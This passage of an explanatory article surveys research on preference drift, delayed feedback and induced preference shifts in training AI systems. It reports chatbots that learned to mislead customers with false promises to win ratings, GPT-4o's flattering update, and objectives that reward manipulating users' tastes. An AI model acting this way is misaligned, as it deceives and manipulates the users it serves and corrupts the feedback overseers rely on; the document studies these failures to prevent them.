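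The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. It needs a date for every comparison but almost no extra computation.

Here is how it would work for the assistant at the end of week ten, with equal numbers of comparisons each week and $\gamma$ applied once a week:

| γ per week | Weight on comparisons since the change | Weighted win rate of long replies | Long replies after training | Effective weeks of data |
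|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.38 | 45% | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.28 | 8% | 3.0 |

The assistant gets close to the correct 6% only with strong forgetting, which leaves it with the equivalent of three weeks of data. The forgetting factor also discounts old comparisons that are still valid, such as those about contract explanations.

### What the theory guarantees

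Son and colleagues split the error into a learning part, which comes from having limited and noisy data, and a tracking part, which comes from drift. These correspond to the scatter and the lag in the window calculation. They analyse a simplified policy that scores replies from $d$ features, and assume that every time step has some data and that the developer knows a variation budget $B$. They set

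$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

and conclude that the reward lost at time $T$ is at most of the order $d\sqrt{B}\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons.

For fixed preferences, the bound usually shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Under drift, it takes 16 times as much. The result matches only a bound for comparisons that contain wrong labels, although the paper's conclusion describes it as matching methods for fixed preferences.

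The guarantee can't hold for every change that the assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay the same while the data is collected, then change just before time $T$. The change can fit within the budget, but no comparison reflects it, so no amount of older data could make the loss shrink to zero. The proof effectively averages the harm from a change over all time steps, which works only if the drift is spread evenly rather than concentrated near the end. The bound therefore doesn't protect against a recent, sudden change.

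When the drift is even, the rate can probably be improved. If the same total drift is spread over a longer run, the window calculation gives an error that falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Research on linear bandits has made a similar improvement. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports that earlier methods had total regret of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, and that a later one reduced it to $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the set of options stays fixed. Regret per round therefore improves from $T^{-1/4}$ to $T^{-1/3}$. Work on forgetting factors for the logistic curve and related models continues, for example in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026).

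### Four tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on one artificial problem and three text datasets. In each test, they trained the policy on data from 100 time steps, then measured how often its implied reward was higher for the reply that people, or a stand-in for people, would prefer at step 101. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The artificial problem had 16 options, eight parameters and 20 comparisons per step. Preferences stayed fixed for the first 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO was right more than 80% of the time for every $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. The theoretical formula would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, which is within that range.

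DPO with a sliding window eventually did about as well as NS-DPO, but it took more training steps, even with a window of 33, which covered only the final period of fixed preferences. Longer windows included conflicting judgements and lowered its accuracy. The forgetting factor made training faster and was easier to set than the window length, but it did not produce a better final policy.

The second test used surveys of people in different countries about global issues. Son and colleagues started with American answers, shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and ended with a period of only the second country's answers. They kept only cases in which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model from Meta, was right more than 60% of the time after NS-DPO training with $\gamma = 0.95$, and about 55% after ordinary DPO. Adding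 the time step to each prompt barely improved DPO's results.

That value of $\gamma$ puts 82% of the weight on the final third of the data and less than 3% on the first third. The gain is still modest, perhaps because the test used questions that the model hadn't seen in training.

For the third test, the researchers took prompts and replies from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses, and used two reward models in place of human labellers. One labelled the comparisons before step 51, 66 or 81, and the other labelled the rest. Their labels differed on between 50% and 100% of the training pairs, depending on the version of the test. The test used 10,000 training comparisons and 500 test comparisons.

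When the reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. With more disagreement, DPO learned the old preferences, especially after a late change. If every preference flips at step 81, 80% of the labels contradict the current preferences. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 gives the newest 20 steps about 65% of the weight, so the correct labels outweigh the outdated ones. NS-DPO stayed above 50% throughout, so it avoided learning the preferences backwards, though a score above 50% does not always mean that it learned them well.

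The fourth test used prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless replies. One reward model score measured helpfulness and another measured safety, and the labels switched from following the helpfulness score to following the safety score. This could matter in practice, because the more helpful answer to a question about robbing a shop is usually the less safe one. With 15,000 training comparisons and a gradual change, NS-DPO was more than ten percentage points more accurate than DPO. When the change in the third and fourth tests was sudden, the gap reached about 20 points if the change was also recent and affected most pairs.

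### How much the tests prove

These results are good evidence that weighting comparisons by age helps when a large change has happened and the weight falls at a suitable rate. They don't show that a developer could find that rate without knowing about the change.

In the fourth test, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change $t_{cp}$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{cp}}$$

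This reduces the weight of a comparison to about 1% or less by the time it is as old as the change. For a change at step 66, $\gamma$ is about 0.86. Ordinary DPO didn't use the date of the change. Anyone who knew the date could simply train DPO on the comparisons made afterwards, but the tests with language models didn't include that baseline or a sliding window. The UltraFeedback results are more convincing on this point because $\gamma$ was 0.95 regardless of the date.

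Son and colleagues also recommend NS-DPO when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have drifted, because it matched DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift. But with a forgetting factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, the 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 3,850 equally weighted ones, which was evidently still enough. With only a few hundred comparisons from doctors or lawyers, the same forgetting factor could make the model noticeably worse.

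No one changed their mind in any of the four tests. The survey answers came from real people, but the drift was simulated by replacing one country's answers with another's. Real judgements also vary for reasons other than drift. On the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, a learner with a strong forgetting factor would mostly follow the last rating.

*Moral Change or Noise?* provides some evidence from real people questioned over several sessions. Three common kinds of preference model made significantly more errors for participants whose responses were unstable. The researchers also tested whether one of these, a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model, made more errors as time since training increased. For participants with unstable preferences, the increase was statistically significant in three of four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth (p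 = 0.06). So models of real people can go out of date. These results don't show whether a forgetting factor would have helped, since a model of someone who answers inconsistently will make many errors however it weights the data.

The evidence for using recent data is more direct in tasks where facts and language change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared old and new data for continued training in two subject areas. Five-year-old data did worse than current data in every year tested. The researchers also simulated a limited budget for expert labels by fine-tuning a model on cybersecurity examples drawn either from all previous years or from the latest year only. They recommend considering recency when choosing which examples experts should label, but they don't suggest discarding old data.

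### Changing one preference at a time

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old judgements whether or not the person has since contradicted them. Suppose a user liked both comedies and westerns in January and gave two comedies poor ratings in June. The January opinion of comedies is out of date, but nothing suggests that the user has stopped liking westerns. The forgetting factor still reduces the weight of both January opinions.

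*WASP* (2026) tests these cases separately. In its artificial film ratings, a user starts with likes and dislikes for several genres. Later ratings reverse some of these preferences, confirm others and don't cover the rest, which still apply. The paper also reports that, in real data, two product reviews or two research abstracts by the same person were less similar the further apart in time they were written. This could reflect gradual changes in preference, but people also review different products and move to new research topics.

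Another approach is to store preferences outside the policy. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent has an explicit memory of what its user likes and checks it before acting. Feedback can add an entry, such as a liking for energy-efficient appliances, or replace one, such as a favourite drink. The agent can follow a change after a single correction, without retraining or weakening its other entries. This works best for preferences that someone can state in a sentence. It also faces the window problem with very little data, because the system must decide whether one unusual order reflects a hot day or a new favourite drink.

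Storing a new preference doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated conversations spread over six months, in which life events change what users want. When a preference has changed, the user's original choice appears among the wrong answers. The benchmark also records when each preference last came up, which helps distinguish a model that retrieved the wrong preference from one that found the right preference but failed to update it.

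## Delay and drift together

A learner can weight recent judgements well and still be out of date, because even its newest judgement describes what people wanted some time ago. If every judgement arrives $D$ steps late, the average age of those in a window of $W$ rises from $W/2$ to $W/2 + D$. With preferences moving by $v$ per judgement and single judgements scattering by $\sigma$, the error of the window becomes

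$$\text{error} \approx v\left(\frac{W}{2} + D\right) + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{W}}$$

The added part, $vD$, is the distance preferences move while a judgement is on its way. It doesn't depend on $W$, so the best window is as long as before. With the earlier values of $\sigma = 1$, $v = 0.001$ and $W = 100$, the errors are:

| Delay D (in judgements) | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from the window | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
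| Error from the delay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

### Why more data doesn't help

If a developer collects judgements eight times as fast and adjusts the window, the error from the window halves to 0.075. The error from the delay stays the same, because preferences move an eighth as far between judgements but eight times as many judgements are outstanding at any moment. If the delay was originally 100 judgements, the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.175, and no amount of data can bring it below the 0.1 that comes from the delay.

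When the win rate of long replies falls by 0.1 percentage points per comparison, a delay of 100 comparisons raises the error of the assistant's estimate from about 9 percentage points to 19.

Late feedback can even be worse than none. Suppose users switch between preferring long and short replies every three weeks, and their feedback takes three weeks to arrive. An assistant that follows the feedback perfectly will write the wrong kind of reply every week and earn 0.5 per reply. One that ignores feedback and always writes long replies will be right half the time and earn an average of 1 per reply.

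Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that a learner whose only feedback arrives $D$ steps late can't learn at all if the environment changes abruptly every $D$ steps.

Delay and drift also multiply each other in the theory of online convex optimisation, where a learner repeatedly picks a point, such as a target reply length, and later finds out which direction would have been better. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, proved that the dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order

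$$\sqrt{D\,T\,(P+1)}$$

where $P$ is the total distance the best point moves and $D$ is the average delay, counted as 1 when feedback arrives in the same round. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, the regret is 100 with neither delay nor drift. A delay of 100 multiplies it by 10, and a movement of 8 multiplies it by 3. With both, it is 3,000, or 30 times as large.

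Their algorithm runs several copies of gradient descent with different learning rates and gives more weight to the copies that have done well, because the best rate depends on how far the target will move. The proof also covers judgements that arrive out of order, which is common with human feedback because one user may answer today's question before another answers a question from last month.

### Learning from early signals

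A learner can avoid this limit if something informative happens before the final outcome. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a book recommendation service that finds out immediately whether a user downloads a book, but only much later whether they read it. Download rates change as each book's popularity changes. But if the probability that someone who downloads a book will read it stays constant over time, the service can learn that probability from old data and apply it to today's downloads.

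In their model, the learner picks one of $K$ options and immediately sees one of $m$ possible signals. The reward arrives $D$ rounds later. The expected reward of option $a$ at time $t$ is

$$\rho_t(a) = \sum_s p_t(s \mid a)\,\theta_s$$

where $p_t(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the option produces signal $s$, and $\theta_s$ is the average reward that follows that signal. The probabilities of the signals may change, but $\theta_s$ must stay fixed. The reward must also depend only on the signal, whichever option produced it.

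Suppose the assistant's users say three weeks later whether a reply helped them. Right after reading it, they either move on or ask for a rewrite. Of those who move on, 90% later say the reply helped, compared with 30% of those who ask for a rewrite. Before the change in week five, users move on after 80% of long replies and 40% of short ones. The estimated value of a long reply is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and that of a short one is 0.54. When tastes swap, requests for rewrites after long replies rise within hours, and the estimates swap once the assistant has seen enough of these requests, without the three-week wait.

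The algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the signal probabilities from the undelayed signals in a sliding window of recent rounds, and $\theta_s$ from all the rewards received so far. It adds a bonus to each signal's estimated value, with larger bonuses for signals that have few recorded rewards. For each option, it also shifts probability towards the most valuable signals, as far as is plausible given the recent data. It picks the option with the highest resulting value, so it keeps trying options with little data.

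With $N$ abrupt changes, its regret is at most of the order

$$T^{2/3}(NKm)^{1/3} + mD + \sqrt{mT}$$

leaving out logarithms. For algorithms that ignore the signals, Vernade and colleagues give a lower limit of the order

$$\sqrt{K(N+1)T} + (N+1)D$$

unless this exceeds $T$. Without signals, a learner pays for the delay again after every change. With them, it pays about once per signal. Take 100,000 rounds, two options, three signals, 49 changes and a delay of 1,000. Leaving out constants, the delay costs 50,000 without signals and 3,000 with them. NSD-UCRL2 pays more for tracking the changes, about 14,000 compared with 3,000, but still comes out well ahead. If there were fewer changes than signals, the guarantee would offer no advantage.

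Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm with four options and three signals over 8,000 rounds. The best option changed every 2,000 rounds, and rewards arrived 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds late. NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant beat every competitor except those that knew when the changes would happen. When the delay was long, even a standard algorithm that restarted at exactly the right moments kept losing reward at a steady rate, because it had no new rewards to learn from for up to half of each period. The researchers chose the window length by comparing three values in a similar test without delays, so a developer who knows less about the changes might see a smaller gain.

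### When the signal stops predicting the outcome

The method depends on $\theta_s$ staying the same, and Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, showed how much. They measured regret against the best fixed option. If the link from signals to outcomes is stable, the best achievable regret is of the order

$$\sqrt{(K + \min(m, D))\,T}$$

even if the link from options to signals changes arbitrarily. If the link from signals to outcomes can change arbitrarily, the regret is of the order $\sqrt{(K+D)T}$, the same as without any signals. With two options, three signals and a delay of 600, a stable link makes the regret about 11 times smaller. With more than 600 signals there is no gain, because the learner needs to see outcomes for each signal before it can interpret it.

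Their algorithm waits until it has about $D$ outcomes for a signal. From then on, it uses the average outcome for that signal in place of the actual outcome, so it no longer has to wait. In a simulation with eight options and a delay of 100, its advantage over an algorithm that ignored signals shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12.

A link can also fail because the same signal means different things after different options. Vernade and colleagues simulated this by making a fraction of the rewards depend directly on the option and pairing those rewards with random signals. In a test with two options and no delay, NSD-UCRL2 did about as well as a standard algorithm when this fraction was 10%. In one case at 30%, the direct rewards favoured one option and the signals favoured the other. The options' true average rewards were 0.52 and 0.56, but NSD-UCRL2 kept choosing the worse option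 because the signals favoured it, while the standard algorithm learned to choose the better one. With delays and changes as well, NSD-UCRL2 still did better than the other algorithms at a low fraction, but none of them performed well at 50%.

In the assistant's case, suppose many users switch to phones after week five. They find it awkward to type a request for a rewrite, so they abandon long replies and move on. The share of users who move on after a long reply is still 80%, so the assistant still estimates the value of a long reply at 0.78. If only 40% of those who move on were helped, the true value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.38. The late judgements will eventually lower the average for users who move on, but this will also lower the estimated value of short replies, because the algorithm keeps only one average per signal.

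### When quick ratings reward false promises

In the bandit models the options are fixed, so they can't change to produce better signals. But a language model rewarded for user satisfaction changes its replies during training, and it may learn to give ones that satisfy people without helping them.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. If they buy a product with the feature, their utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

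A customer who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by giving the customer false hopes. Liang and colleagues call this early judgement the foresight value. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a world model (a model that predicts what happens next) simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator sees the result before rating the chatbot. Because the world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product, the chatbot can't exploit any mistakes the model makes by exaggerating.

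The simulation has to run far enough ahead to compare policies accurately. With a discount factor of $\kappa$ and rewards that vary by at most 1 per step, stopping after $n$ steps can cause an error of up to $\kappa^{n+1}/(1-\kappa)$ in the estimated difference between two policies. For $\kappa = 0.9$, this bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40, compared with a possible total of 10.

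The researchers trained two small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, with a reward model | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
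| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. They still gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose while utility fell. Similar problems appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants or courses.

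Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
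| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who compared the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either. First ratings predicted utility among users of the hindsight chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not detectably among users of the other one (p = 0.47). Training a policy on an early signal has this weakness because a customer whom the chatbot has misled can be as happy at first as one who has heard the truth, even though their purchases turn out differently.

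These experiments are a favourable test of simulation because the world model only had to check whether a product had a listed feature. A model can't look up the consequences of career advice in the same way. Even so, the world model's accuracy mattered less than one might expect. Utility under PPO was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B acted as its own world model, compared with 0.18 for the larger model.

Feedback also depends on what the evaluator sees. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The simulated outcome showed only that the purchase met the requirement, so the evaluator could not tell that the customer could have saved $180.

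### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

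The company's checks relied on quick judgements too. Its standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. The problem was clear two days later. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

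OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

Research on where sycophancy comes from partly supports this account. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising against a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring replies. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy came from stages before preference training. The two findings are compatible, since preference training can only amplify a tendency that the model already has. The open models also learned from comparisons in research datasets, which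 may reward flattery less than a thumbs-up from the person being flattered does.

### Forecasting the drift

A learner could also work out where preferences are heading. If they move at a steady speed, it can fit a straight line to the last $W$ judgements and extend it to the present. The line has no lag, but any error in its slope grows with distance. The typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{W} + \frac{12\,(W/2 + D)^2}{W^3}}$$

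With a delay of 100 and a window of 100, the forecast's error is 0.53, about twice the 0.25 of a plain average. With a window of 1,000, it falls to 0.07. At a delay of 1,000, the longer window gives an error of 0.17, compared with 1.15 for the plain average. Forecasting can therefore remove most of the error from delay, but only if preferences have drifted at the same speed for a long time and continue to do so. If the drift stopped just after the latest available judgement, extending the line over a delay of 1,000 would overshoot by 1.

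Suppose users' tastes change gradually, so that the reward difference between long and short replies falls from 1 to −1 in five equal weekly steps from week six to week ten. Short replies become better in week eight. With a three-week delay, an assistant that follows the feedback switches to short replies in week 11, while one that projects the latest weekly change three weeks ahead switches in week nine. But in week 13, the second assistant receives feedback showing that the difference fell to −1, and it predicts −2.2 although tastes have settled. It might then shorten even the contract explanations. If tastes had instead changed overnight in week six, both assistants would have switched in week nine, because the earlier feedback would have shown no trend to project.

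In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested forecasting on moral values. They fine-tuned language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used these models in place of people. A learner received each century's preferences in turn. It either trained on the latest preferences or extrapolated from past ones, one century ahead in one version and two in the other.

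Following the latest preferences with DPO gave the best scores, both for matching the current century (7.03, against 6.95 and 6.68 for the two forecasts) and for matching later ones (31.7, against 31.3 and 30.1). Forecasting sometimes helped when the learner used RLHF with a separate reward model, but it never scored as high as the best DPO result. After some forecasting runs, the model could no longer follow instructions.

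Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. With only nine steps, each a century long, the results are also weak evidence about preferences that change over weeks. Still, they give no reason to expect a simple forecast to do better than following current preferences when the direction of change is hard to predict.

### Choosing between the remedies

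When human judgements arrive late, a developer can wait for them, use an early proxy, simulate the outcome or forecast how preferences will drift. Each choice replaces the missing information with an assumption.

| Choice | What has to be true | How it can fail for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Preferences move little during the delay | It keeps writing long replies for three weeks after tastes change |
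| Use an early proxy | The signal predicts the outcome equally well over time and for every kind of reply | Phone users abandon long replies without complaining |
| Simulate the outcome | The simulated people react as real ones do now | A simulated reader patiently finishes all 400 words |
| Forecast the drift | The recent trend continues | It goes on shortening replies after tastes have settled |

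Waiting is the safest choice when preferences change slowly. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes asking willing users for their opinion again days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate a model and, once they had validated the measure, to train it. Such answers would have exposed the misleading shopping chatbot, but they can't reveal a change in taste until the delay has passed.

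A proxy that is wrong by an amount $b$ is better than waiting when $b$ is smaller than $vD$. At $v = 0.001$, a proxy with an error of 0.3 is worse than waiting if the delay is 100 judgements, but better if it is 1,000. However, training a policy on the proxy can increase $b$, so a proxy that looks accurate beforehand may not stay accurate. In the shopping experiment, PPO with immediate feedback produced higher ratings but lower utility than DPO.

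Message length can be a misleading proxy for what users want, even before training. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between length and rating, so length accounted for about half a percent of the variation in ratings. The averages alone seem to show that users wanted longer messages, since highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters and low-rated ones 1,275.

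Simulation can cover conversations as well as purchases. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. The weak point is that simulated users may not behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and more positive in their feedback than the real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with complementary strengths narrowed the gap somewhat.

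Simulators also go out of date. One built from conversations in week four would evaluate replies in week eight by users' week-four preferences. Using a simulator removes the wait for an outcome, but preferences have still changed since the developer collected its data, so the age of that data replaces $D$ in the formula.

A developer can combine a fast proxy with slow outcomes. For example, the assistant would use requests for rewrites as feedback and adjust to them within hours, while a random sample of users would report three weeks later whether the reply had helped. The developer would use these later reports to update the estimated relationship between rewrite requests and helpfulness, separately for long and short replies. The delay would then add error only to the extent that this relationship changes. If it drifts a fifth as fast as preferences do, a delay of 1,000 judgements adds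 an error of 0.2 instead of 1.

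## When the policy changes the preferences that judge it

The methods in the last two sections are designed to track preferences that change independently of the system. Tracking is not enough for an induced preference shift, which the system itself causes. For example, once the assistant's short replies have turned patient readers into skimmers, short replies are the best choice and add nothing to the assistant's dynamic regret. Dynamic regret measures how closely the assistant follows a change, but not whether the assistant caused it. A forgetting factor like the one in NS-DPO has the same limitation, because it gives the newest judgements more weight regardless of what shaped them.

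### A model of changeable preferences

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, replaced the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is the list

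$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \Theta,\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{T},\ \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states of the world, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions, and $\Theta$ the cognitive states that the person could reach, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the chance of each next state of the world and of the person together.

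In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob has a view on both actions:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, but Bob as a believer always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. More feedback can't resolve Bob's case, because the example already gives the system both of his exact reward functions.

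### Scoring by present or initial preferences

One option is to score each action by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first conspiracy theory then costs 100, and each later one earns 100 because Bob has become a believer. Over $H$ steps, the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Leaving Bob alone earns a total reward of $10H$ over $H$ steps. After two steps, influencing him has earned 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing him earns more for every horizon above two. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues put TAMER in the same group.

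Scoring every action by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out in his natural state. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest by chance, it will convert him again, because it is still using the old reward function. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not prevent this preference lock-in, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

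A system that acts on someone's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

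Adding up rewards over time assumes that a point of reward means the same to Bob before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and current methods for learning rewards don't guarantee that. A defender of present preferences might reply that the numbers in Bob's case must be wrong, because if he truly dreads the change, his objection should outweigh all the later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither version of him would have a reason to stop.

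### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count. Several refer to a person's natural course, meaning how their preferences would develop if the system did nothing. The third column shows what happens to Bob over ten steps if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Result for Bob | Main failure |
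|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting preferences, or serves an ambition that makes the person unhappy |
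| Natural shifts reward | Those on the person's natural course | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the policy may not alter their natural course | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan |
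| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Standard RLHF roughly matches the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after it may already have persuaded or flattered them. It also roughly matches the myopic objective when the system learns from one reply at a time.

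Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but that isn't enough reason to choose one of them. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana on the sofa. Some people will think the trainer should respect her wish not to be nudged, but anyone who wants to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone needs information that the reward functions don't contain.

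Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest to a safe rule. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means the policy must score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without getting worse under another.

Even a unanimously approved policy can make someone feel worse, though. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to one, so the policy satisfies ParetoUD. But his reward at the time falls from −1 to −5. He is still one unit short of his aim, so the extra loss comes from worry. ParetoUD doesn't count this loss because it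 compares the two outcomes by one version of Charlie at a time. The anxious version's worry lowers its rating of both outcomes equally, so it cancels out.

### Why a shorter horizon helps only partly

Bob's case suggests that a simple remedy is to stop the system from planning three steps ahead. To examine this remedy, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change from the person's natural course, and say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy causes such a change. This includes unintended side effects.

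A shorter horizon helps because a system that learns from single replies can't discover a plan that takes ten replies. Influence may also lower reward at first, as it does with Bob, and a short horizon leaves too little time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, scoring by present preferences makes influence optimal once the horizon is long enough.

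However, a system with a short horizon doesn't account for harms that appear later. A misleading headline gets a click now but erodes the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will favor clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Some kinds of influence are optimal only for intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then a reward that starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step, while inaction gives 1 per step. Influence is then optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Cutting the horizon from 10 steps to 5 would remove the incentive to influence, but cutting it from 20 to 10 would create it. A real system has many possible kinds of influence, each optimal over its own range of horizons, so a longer horizon that removes the incentive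 for clickbait might create one for encouraging compulsive use.

### Recommenders that move their users' tastes

These examples assume that a system will discover how to increase its reward by influencing preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At each step, a recommender showed a user a list of items, the user chose one, and their preferences could then shift. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content is available for them or because people with strong tastes engage more.

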